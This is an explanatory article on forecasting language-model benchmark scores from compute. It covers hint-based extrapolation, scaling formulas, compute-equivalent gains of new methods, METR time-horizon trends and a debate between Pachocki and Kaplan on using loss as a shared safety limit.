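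The kennel problem from the 2021 verifier experiments shows how truncation leaves the model fewer steps to do. Solving it in full means calculating that the three German shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the two bulldogs 6, adding these to get 21, and multiplying by 7. If the prompt already contains the 15 and the 6, the model only needs to do the addition and the multiplication. The researchers removed the final answer from the solutions they showed so that a model couldn't copy it.

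Hendrycks and colleagues had tried partial solutions on MATH in 2021, but with only one size of model. Van Adrichem and colleagues varied both model size and the amount of help, so they could measure how much help is equivalent to a given increase in compute.

With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at each level.

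### One formula for compute and help

To turn these scores into a forecast, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a single formula to all of them:

score(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

In this formula, C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so it is 20 for a model trained with 10^20 FLOPs. σ is the logistic S-curve. A is the highest score the curve can reach and B is the lowest. F is a floor, which keeps the predicted score flat until the curve rises above it. The remaining constants set how strongly compute and help affect the predicted score.

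The curve depends on a weighted sum of compute and help, so a model can reach the same score with less of one and more of the other. Raising H by 1 has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁, or multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁).

Here is an invented example with A at 100%, B at zero, F at 2.5%, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −47:

| Training compute | Help (H) | β₁C + β₂H + β₃ | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
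| 10^20 | 0 | −7 | 2.5% (the floor) |
| 10^20 | 0.75 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 10^20 | 1 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 10^23 | 0 | −1 | 26.9% |

Here, the small model with full help (one unit) matches a model with a thousand times its compute and no help. In practice, the researchers estimate the constants from small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero and C to the large model's value.

The forecast depends mainly on the assumption that extra compute has the same effect on the curve with and without help. The small models give only indirect evidence for this, because their scores without help stay near the minimum. Finishing someone else's solution is also a somewhat different skill from starting one. A larger model might improve faster at reading hints than at mathematics, which would make the forecast too high.

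With logit mixing, the assumption held up well on Delphi. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to every model and level of help, its average error was 1.7 points, no higher than with separate curves for each model and each level. For masking and truncation, the formula's average errors were 3.1 and 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 and 1.6 for the separate curves.

### The forecast of 25.9%

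The logit-mixing formula, fitted to Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, predicted the score of the 10^23-FLOP model to within 3 points. A standard S-curve fitted to the same models' scores alone gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOPs to the standard fit still left its prediction 12 points too low.

The standard curve can also overshoot, as it does when fitted to only the three smallest models, each trained with at least 5,600 times less compute than the largest. The direction of the error changes because the slope depends on tiny differences between scores near zero. If one small model gets a few more answers right, the curve can rise steeply, while slightly flatter scores can delay the rise by several orders of magnitude. The 2021 projection for MATH was fragile for the same reason.

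Training the small models more than once made the forecasts much more accurate. Two runs with the same settings but different random starting points produce slightly different models. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three runs at every budget except the largest, which reduced their average error over nine choices of fitted models from 10.2 points with the original single runs to 3.3. Small runs take little compute compared with the target model, so a developer could easily repeat them, but a forecaster who relies on published models often can't get repeat runs.

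The choice of hint also affected the forecasts. Many small Delphi models got little help from a written solution, and with truncation those below 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% even when they saw all of it. In extrapolations across more than a factor of ten in compute, forecasts were much too low with masking and much too high with truncation. Averaging the two worked well, partly because their errors cancelled.

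These results are less convincing than a forecast made in advance, like Marin's forecast of loss. The largest Delphi model already existed when van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their formula, and they had many choices to make about the type of hint, the teacher and the shape of the curve. They fitted the formula without the large model's scores, but knowing those scores can still influence which methods researchers keep. There was only one training run at 10^23 FLOPs, so nobody knows how much its score would vary if the run were repeated.

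They also tested masking and truncation on other models, using two harder benchmarks, AIME (an American mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions). In one case, the standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen 2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. The average of the predictions from the two hint methods was 3 points off.

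Across all the models and benchmarks in the main comparison, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. That comparison favours hints, because van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases in which every model already scored above zero, where an ordinary curve has a trend to fit. Except for Delphi, the families consist of released models not designed as a scaling series, so their members may differ in more than size.

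Logit mixing worked much worse on some of these families. The largest suitable teacher for Qwen 2.5 came from the same family, and at intermediate levels of help the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones. A small model tends to give its most likely next token a lower probability, so mixing in the teacher's logits replaces that token with the teacher's choice more often. At H = 1, when the two models had different most likely tokens, the teacher's token ranked first after mixing 51% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter one. The same value of H therefore gave the smaller model more help.

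All three methods, as the researchers used them, require a correct written solution to every problem. GSM8K and MATH both came with solutions, so a forecaster in 2021 could have tried masking or truncation. Solutions are harder to get for benchmarks at the edge of current ability. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers had to generate solutions with leading models, keep those that reached the right answer, and have another model remove the answer from them. This process can't be used for problems that no person or model has yet solved.

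### Why studies of predictability disagree

Other studies appear to conflict, mostly because the researchers tested different things. Lourie, Hu and Cho found in 2025 that only 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Later that year, Krajewski and colleagues reported that a simple formula reliably predicts scores from compute.

One difference is the kind of task they chose. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, point out that none of the 46 tasks, taken from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, requires a model to write out an answer. The 39% figure is therefore weak evidence about GSM8K or MATH, which do.

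On multiple-choice tests, even a perfect forecast of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer may not show whether the model will choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct one of four options. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly, but if one wrong option gets all 0.6, the model answers incorrectly.

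Schaeffer and colleagues explain that such effects needn't average out over many questions, because a small shift in probability between two options changes the mark only if it changes which option is most probable. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with a graded measure, the Brier score, didn't solve the problem, because that measure also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but don't establish whether that would work.

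On GSM8K, the studies are easier to compare:

| Forecast | Gap in compute between the largest fitted model and the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct formula | up to 6.7 times | off by 5.6 points on average |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025, one attempt | various | reliable up to about 100 times |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, standard curve | 10 times | 12 points too low |
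| van Adrichem and colleagues, standard curve | 1,000 times | 13 points too low |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, logit mixing | 1,000 times | within 3 points |

Distance alone can't explain these results, because the standard curve for Delphi failed across only a tenfold gap. The scores in the fit matter more. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because they found that lower scores were noisy and disturbed the fit. The same rule would exclude every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOPs. So their finding that direct fits are reliable applies once models have begun to solve a benchmark. They state this condition themselves, reporting that each task has a compute threshold below which the fits are brittle.

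### The direct formula and its rivals

Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on as many as 350 billion tokens and fitted this formula to each benchmark, with Q standing for the score as a fraction:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Here C is compute itself, and A and α are fitted constants. With little compute, the right-hand side is large and the score is close to zero. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the score rises towards 100% along an S-shaped curve. Scores on multiple-choice tests were first rescaled so that random guessing counted as zero.

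They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and used it to predict larger ones. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. An error of that size may be acceptable to a company choosing between training methods, but it is large for a prediction that covers a less than tenfold increase in compute.

A more flexible formula, with a bend in the middle, did worse on GSM8K, missing by 8.1 points. In a separate comparison averaged over the benchmarks, it matched the runs used to fit it more closely than the simple formula did, but predicted the larger runs less accurately. Extra constants let a curve follow chance variation in the small models, which there is no reason to expect in larger ones. Two-step methods based on loss had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the simple formula.

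That is evidence against two-step methods only where both approaches have a trend to fit. Marin chose a two-step method because the Delphi models scored close to zero, a range that Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula excludes.

### Testing old models as if they were new

Schaeffer and colleagues studied the problem with Pythia, an older series of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used copies saved at different points in training, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and tested them on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. To see how far ahead one could forecast on GSM8K, they backtested, repeatedly leaving out the models trained with more compute and using the rest to predict the largest model's performance.

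They allowed each model several attempts and counted a problem as solved if at least one was right. This makes very weak models easier to measure. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 0.1% chance of solving it in one attempt, but about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Repeated attempts serve a similar purpose to hints but take far more computation for problems that a model almost never solves. In van Adrichem and colleagues' comparison, hints gave better forecasts.

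Predictions for one attempt and for 100 attempts became reliable once the fit included a model within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed a model within about one and a half orders of magnitude. When all the models in the fit were smaller than that, the errors grew and the fitted constants changed from one fit to the next.

Schaeffer and colleagues judged reliability by the error in the logarithm of the success rate, which settled at about 10% for one attempt. If the true rate were 2%, an error of that size could put the forecast as low as about 1.4% or as high as about 3%. Those figures are less than two percentage points apart, but the higher is more than double the lower. The same forecast could therefore look accurate when error is measured in percentage points and inaccurate when it is measured relative to the true rate.

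Their formula also includes a constant, E, which Krajewski and colleagues leave out:

−ln(success rate) = E + A / C^α

If E is above zero, the success rate cannot reach 100%, however much compute a developer uses. For one attempt at GSM8K, the fitted E was about 2, which implies a ceiling of e^−2, or about 14%. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, the fit became tighter and E rose to 3.87, which implies a ceiling of about 2%.

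Other models have nearly solved GSM8K, so neither ceiling can be a limit of the benchmark itself. They might describe a limit on models trained exactly like Pythia, but the two formulas put that limit in very different places, even though both describe the same models reasonably well. Within about two orders of magnitude, the choice of formula made little difference to the forecast. Over the distances of the 2021 projections, it would determine whether the forecast ever reaches a target score, and the data give little basis for choosing.

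The fit is tighter because the Delphi recipe adjusts model size and the amount of training text together. Developers can use the same compute to train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on less, and variation in that split adds scatter. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that their formula for compute follows from the one for parameters and tokens if developers always choose the best split. The Pythia models did not follow such a rule. The finished models all trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size, so compute alone is an incomplete description of them.

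A third version of the formula related the success rate to the probability that a model gives to the benchmark's written solutions, instead of to compute or size. Its fitted constants stayed nearly the same even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. However, its predictions were no more accurate overall than those from compute. To apply this version to a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability it will give to the solutions, as in the first step of Marin's method.

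### Learning the shape of the curve from other training runs

All these formulas assume that scores follow a particular shape. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a small neural network to predict the rest of a score curve from its early part. They used 9,504 curves, covering 66 tasks in 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Some curves rise, some level off and some fall, so the network could learn patterns that no single formula covers.

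In the tests, Hu and colleagues gave the network the scores from the first 20% of a training run and had it predict the rest. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that converts loss into scores, although the curve had the advantage of using the true loss at each later point.

The network also received the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 words, whereas a standard forecast uses only their average. Hu and colleagues argue that averaging throws away useful information. Their results support this, but most of the improvement seems to come from knowing the model's earlier scores on the task rather than from the extra detail about its loss. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the logistic curve had an average error of 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for a version of the network that was given only the earlier scores and 1.9 for the full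 network.

The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. Most of the other studies report average errors but not the uncertainty of each prediction, and a developer deciding whether to spend a large sum on one training run needs both.

These results don't settle whether small models can predict a large one. The network predicts the later part of a training run from the early part, so the developer must already have chosen the model's size and begun training it. Its tasks are also multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, on which even weak models get some questions right. On GSM8K, scores may stay near zero throughout the early part of a run, and a network that learned mainly from past scores would have little information to predict from.

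### What fixing the recipe leaves out

A forecast for one training recipe can be accurate but of little use for predicting what people will do with the finished model. Delphi's predicted GSM8K score of about 26% applies to the model after pretraining alone. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* is the same 25-billion-parameter model after a short period of reinforcement learning on the harder problems from MATH. During that training, its share of correct answers rose from about 4% to 29%.

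Some of this rise may be memorisation, since the model was trained on the same problems 20 times. Its page describes the resulting skill as narrow, and the model still makes mistakes when combining several quantities. But no curve fitted to the pretrained Delphi models includes the gain, even if the curve predicts their loss accurately.

The training text also matters. Krajewski and colleagues drew 10% of their training text from a collection of mathematical problems and solutions. The models they held back for testing were trained with at most 40% of the compute used for the largest Delphi model, yet the reported errors imply that they scored about 58% on GSM8K, more than twice that model's score. The test conditions may have differed, so the training text may not explain the whole gap. A developer who had trained only the Delphi series could have forecast its largest model's score almost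 perfectly without learning that a different mixture of text might do so much better.

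## Whether the same compute keeps buying the same score

Marin could forecast Delphi's loss accurately partly because it used one recipe throughout. Over several years, though, developers change their training text, their fine-tuning and the way they prompt a model. Anyone forecasting that far ahead has to estimate what a given amount of compute will achieve with methods that don't exist yet. Past methods give some idea of how much difference new ones can make.

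### What a better method is worth in compute

The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a better method. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute, C, and measure its score without the new method.
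2. Measure the score with the method, using the same C.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would produce the higher score without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

On GSM8K, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a verifier scored higher than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter version without one. OpenAI trained both models on 300 billion tokens, so the larger one used about 26 times as much compute, by Davidson and colleagues' estimate. The verifier therefore improved the score by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, which is consistent with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that it helped as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

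Often no larger model has a similar score, so the third step needs a curve of score against compute. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and multiplying compute by r adds s points, then a method that adds d points has a gain of r^(d/s). For example, one group trained a verifier on human marks for each step of a solution, which added about 8 points compared with training it on final answers. Multiplying pretraining compute by about 200 had added 20 points, so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

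Davidson and colleagues applied these methods to published results. Here are some of their estimates:

| Method | Where they measured it | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | more than 26 | none |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | GSM8K | about 9 | none |
| Toolformer (use of a calculator, search engine and other tools) | facts, maths and dates | more than 20 | about 0.1% |
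| WebGPT (use of a web browser) | questions that need long answers | about 13 | about 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | a range of benchmarks | about 10 | about 2.5% |
| InstructGPT (training to follow instructions) | human preferences between answers | more than 3,900 | about 0.3% |

Most of the methods studied had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Some methods also increased the compute needed for each answer, by a factor of about 200 for the verifier.

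The highest figures are the least reliable. By straight-line extrapolation, Minerva's mathematical training and majority voting together were worth a 6-fold increase in compute on GSM8K and a 1.2-million-fold increase on MATH. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. PaLM's MATH score had barely risen with model size, and such a flat curve inflates the estimate. The same effect inflated the 130-fold equivalent for AMPS.

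The gain can also change with the size of the model. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K, so its gain there was below 1. At 540 billion parameters, a straight line through the standard-prompting scores gives a gain of about 300,000. The gain is only about 23 if it is defined as the compute the prompt saves, because a PaLM model of about 24 billion parameters with chain-of-thought prompting would match the largest model's score with standard prompting. Davidson and colleagues point out that both definitions are valid but agree only when a method's gain is the same at every scale.

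For the same reason, a forecaster can't simply multiply the gains from several methods. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining methods brings diminishing returns, but found few studies that measured methods both separately and together. Researchers may also prefer to publish results on benchmarks where their method looks good and extra compute does little.

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. To test the idea that many important advances work only at large scale, Epoch AI added known improvements to a small GPT-2 model with about 165 million parameters and measured how much less compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, is an exception that helped models of every size.

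### How quickly a given level gets cheaper

A forecaster also needs to know how quickly such gains accumulate. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by about a factor of 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall by a factor of 16 to 60 for 2023–2025. At the faster rates, a capability level that took 10^24 FLOPs to reach would take between 2 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^22 a year later.

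The higher estimate includes post-training, which Ho and colleagues mostly left out. It comes from a line through the models that reached some level with less training compute than any earlier model. MIRI calls this "catch-up" progress, because it measures how little training compute developers need to reach a level that others have already reached. These later developers may have an advantage the first one lacked, since they can train a small model on a larger one's solutions, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-4 Turbo.

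### The best scores at a given compute

If compute requirements fall this fast, a curve of score against compute should soon go out of date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that made GSM1k, tested this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* with about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones. Most of the models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that ran the same six benchmarks on openly available models until March 2025.

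They grouped models by the compute used to pretrain the base model, whatever fine-tuning came later. Instead of fitting the average score, they estimated what they call a capability boundary, a score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute don't exceed:

q(C) = y₀ + L × σ(a + b log10(C))

Here σ is the logistic S-curve, y₀ is the lowest score the boundary can take, and y₀ + L is the highest. To find the constants, the researchers used a penalty that weights each point a model scored above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point a model scored below it. This pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models remain above it.

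They did not use the highest score at each level of compute, because one strange result could move the curve. For example, a model with "Benchmaxx" in its name, built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. The highest score also tends to rise as people test more models, even if methods don't improve.

The group divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others each lasting three months. They fitted a curve to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next, using only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods.

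The main test was coverage error, which is the percentage of new models that score on or below the old curve, minus the intended 98%. If the next period has 200 models, about 4 should score above the curve. If 12 do, the curve covers only 94% of the models and the coverage error is −4 percentage points, which suggests that the same compute now produces higher scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOPs | Change between periods |
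|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | stable |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | stable |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | stable |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 82.8% | some increase |
| MATH, level 5 | the hardest MATH problems | 53.9% | clear increase |

For the four stable benchmarks, coverage error stayed within 2% in either direction. This test is less demanding than it may seem, because at −2%, 4% of new models are above the curve, twice the intended share, and the measure doesn't show how far above. Across all six benchmarks, the S-curve's average error in the following period was 2.2%, but a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6%.

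Many models in neighbouring periods also shared the same pretraining. Llama 3 8B alone was the base for 113 to 197 models in each period, so the test partly measured whether people had become better at fine-tuning old models. The periods were short too, and compute requirements would only halve in three months even if they fell by a factor of 16 a year.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test over a longer period, using about 2,400 models that were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and were not on the leaderboard. These included new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On most benchmarks, the best of these models still scored below the leaderboard boundaries. The main exceptions were again on the hardest MATH problems, where the boundary rose mostly for models with a lot of pretraining compute.

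That is hard to reconcile with a 16-fold fall in compute requirements each year. The two studies may differ because MIRI combined several abilities into one measure and followed only the most efficient models. The kind of task clearly matters. On MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, models straight from pretraining were already close to the boundary. They were far below it on MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks where the boundary moved, so better post-training is a likely reason.

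Parameter counts were a much less stable guide to scores. In a separate analysis by size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that, between the earliest and latest models, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, and even on MMLU-Pro from 15% to 52%. Newer models of a given size often train on more text, and so use more compute.

### Whether leaked questions explain the rise

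If later models had trained on the test questions, the boundary for mathematics could rise without any improvement in ability. Zhang and colleagues looked for this on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions appeared in February of that year. Only models released after that could have trained on them.

The researchers used each model's MATH-500 score to predict its AIME score:

logit(AIME) = α + β logit(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if the model came out after the questions, otherwise 0)

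MATH-500 was public before any of these models appeared, so leaks from it could affect both groups. A leak of AIME questions could help only the later group, which would make γ positive. Among 90 models with comparable MATH-500 scores, γ was positive, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the true value were zero (p = 0.15).

The result shows no clear sign of contamination, but it can't rule out a modest effect. A positive γ would have been hard to interpret, because better reasoning might raise scores more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500.

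### Pooling tasks and models

Combining several tasks can also make a forecast more stable. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), but 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Some tasks improve earlier than expected and others later, so the errors partly cancel in an average. MATH and GSM8K each test one kind of ability, so the 2021 projections benefited little from this effect.

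In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled results from about 100 public models from different families. They assumed that a few underlying abilities explain most benchmark scores, and that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. A forecaster can estimate a new family's efficiency from a few simple tests, then use results from other families to help predict its scores on harder tests. This approach let them predict GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions.

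Zhang and colleagues found partial support for this assumption in their data. Three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across the six benchmarks, but only one clearly rose with pretraining compute.

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index from nearly 40 benchmarks. It estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, so a model gets a high rating for doing well on tests where other capable models do poorly. The index can compare two models even if they haven't been given the same tests, and it can keep rising after individual benchmarks have become too easy.

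The pooled index still rose faster after reasoning models arrived. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and finds that progress was almost twice as fast over the next two years as over the previous two.

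### Two curves that fit equally well

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which a count of pretraining compute leaves out. Researchers have therefore begun to fit separate curves to the compute used for reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two usual formulas:

Straight line: R(C) = R₀ + B log(C / C_ref)

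S-curve: R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the score and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. The line rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute, while the S-curve levels off at A. R₀ and B have different values in the two formulas.

An invented example shows how closely they can agree. Suppose reinforcement learning can add at most 30 points, and a model gains half of that with 2 units of compute:

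| Units of compute | Gain on the S-curve | Gain on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 15 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 8 | 24.0 | 25 |
| 16 | 26.7 | 30 |
| 32 | 28.2 | 35 |

A developer who had measured only the first three gains couldn't tell which formula was right. After one more doubling, the forecasts differ by a point, which random variation between tests could easily hide. After three more, they differ by almost 7 points.

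Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in real training. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one on maths problems and the other on both maths and coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the scores from the first 200 training steps, and both matched almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total.

The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The other model's scores began to level off, both on average and on several benchmarks including MATH-500, so the line increasingly overestimated them. The quality of the earlier fits had not indicated which model would level off. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

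The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, both formulas closely approximate the same learning process over a limited range of compute. A good fit within that range is therefore weak evidence that either formula holds outside it. Their test went less than one doubling beyond the data, so it provides little evidence about much longer training.

### Trends over time instead of compute

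Forecasters can avoid having to estimate the value of each new method by plotting progress against the date. Suppose a measure of ability, h, depends on both compute and methods:

log h = a + b log C + m

Here m is the contribution of methods. Extending a curve over compute keeps m fixed. But if developers increase compute and improve methods at a steady pace, log h also rises steadily with time. A line fitted to past data by date then includes the usual rate of improvement in methods, even though the forecaster doesn't know what the next improvement will be.

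A trend in scores over time doesn't separate the effect of spending from the effect of useful ideas, so a forecast based on it fails if spending slows or useful ideas become rarer. This method also needs earlier results, and none existed for MATH when Hendrycks and colleagues released it in March 2021.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built such a history by testing models going back to GPT-2 on the same tasks. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person needs. The chance of success on a task of length t is:

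p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

If h is one hour and β is 0.8, the model has a 50% chance on a one-hour task, 75% on a 15-minute task and 25% on a four-hour task. Unlike a percentage score, the horizon has no upper limit, so it can grow exponentially.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Growth then sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. By November 2026 it was about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

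The original trend therefore underestimated growth. Starting from one hour, a doubling every seven months would give about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Forecasts of a slowdown have not come true so far either. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 data, also estimated roughly tenfold growth a year, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute.

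Long horizons are hard to measure. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Even with the extra tasks, the upper limit of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate. The November change to harder tasks also means the 27-hour figure is not strictly comparable with the one-hour figure from 2025.

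The tasks also favour work that a program can check, which suits reinforcement learning. METR's November tests included some that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

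### The case for a plateau

The strongest challenge to METR's exponential trend is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026), which fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Growth on this curve began to slow after June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

This comparison favours the S-curve. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counted equally for every model. When squared errors are measured on the horizon itself, a 20% error on a two-hour horizon counts 14,400 times as much as one on a one-minute horizon, so the fit depends almost entirely on the few newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

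Later results clearly contradict the simple S-curve. Such a curve is at half its maximum when growth is fastest, which this one puts in June 2025. For the horizon to reach 27 hours, it would have had to be more than 13 hours that month, but three months earlier it was about one hour. The change of tasks is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

They also treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and the other from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. When one levels off, rapid growth in the other can keep the horizon rising. They prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing quickly until the last one levels off, although its growth rate gradually falls. An exponential trend could therefore come from separate inventions whose gains each level off, and it would end if no new ones arrived.

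In Ge and colleagues' fit, basic ability was growing fastest in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, then flattened. METR's results four months later show no flattening, so either reasoning had more room to improve than the fit implied or other advances had begun to drive progress. Ge and colleagues had presented a plateau only as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, and had called for later data to decide between the two.

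### A limit based on loss

The choice of measure now affects policy. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use perplexity to set shared safety limits. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so each can be calculated from the other. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if there were two equally likely options.

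In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that later methods mainly put that intelligence to use. He proposes that companies agree on a series of limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

OpenAI published its own results to support the idea. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on private code, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Models with very different abilities can therefore have similar losses, so a limit would have to be precise.

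Loss has an advantage over training compute as a basis for limits because it also reflects better pretraining methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for tracking progress. He also quotes a comment that loss is much better than compute alone, since a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

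Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it misses much of what makes current models capable.

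The Rupture Brief reports from Kaplan's figures that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. Epoch AI's index gives o1 a similar score. If the two indexes use the same scale, models without reasoning training would have needed about two and a half years to gain those 15.5 points.

Kaplan also points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so their figures can't be compared directly. A company that had reached the limit could also keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning, which he warns may be more dangerous than further pretraining. In his reply, he raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies and testing models before and after reinforcement learning.
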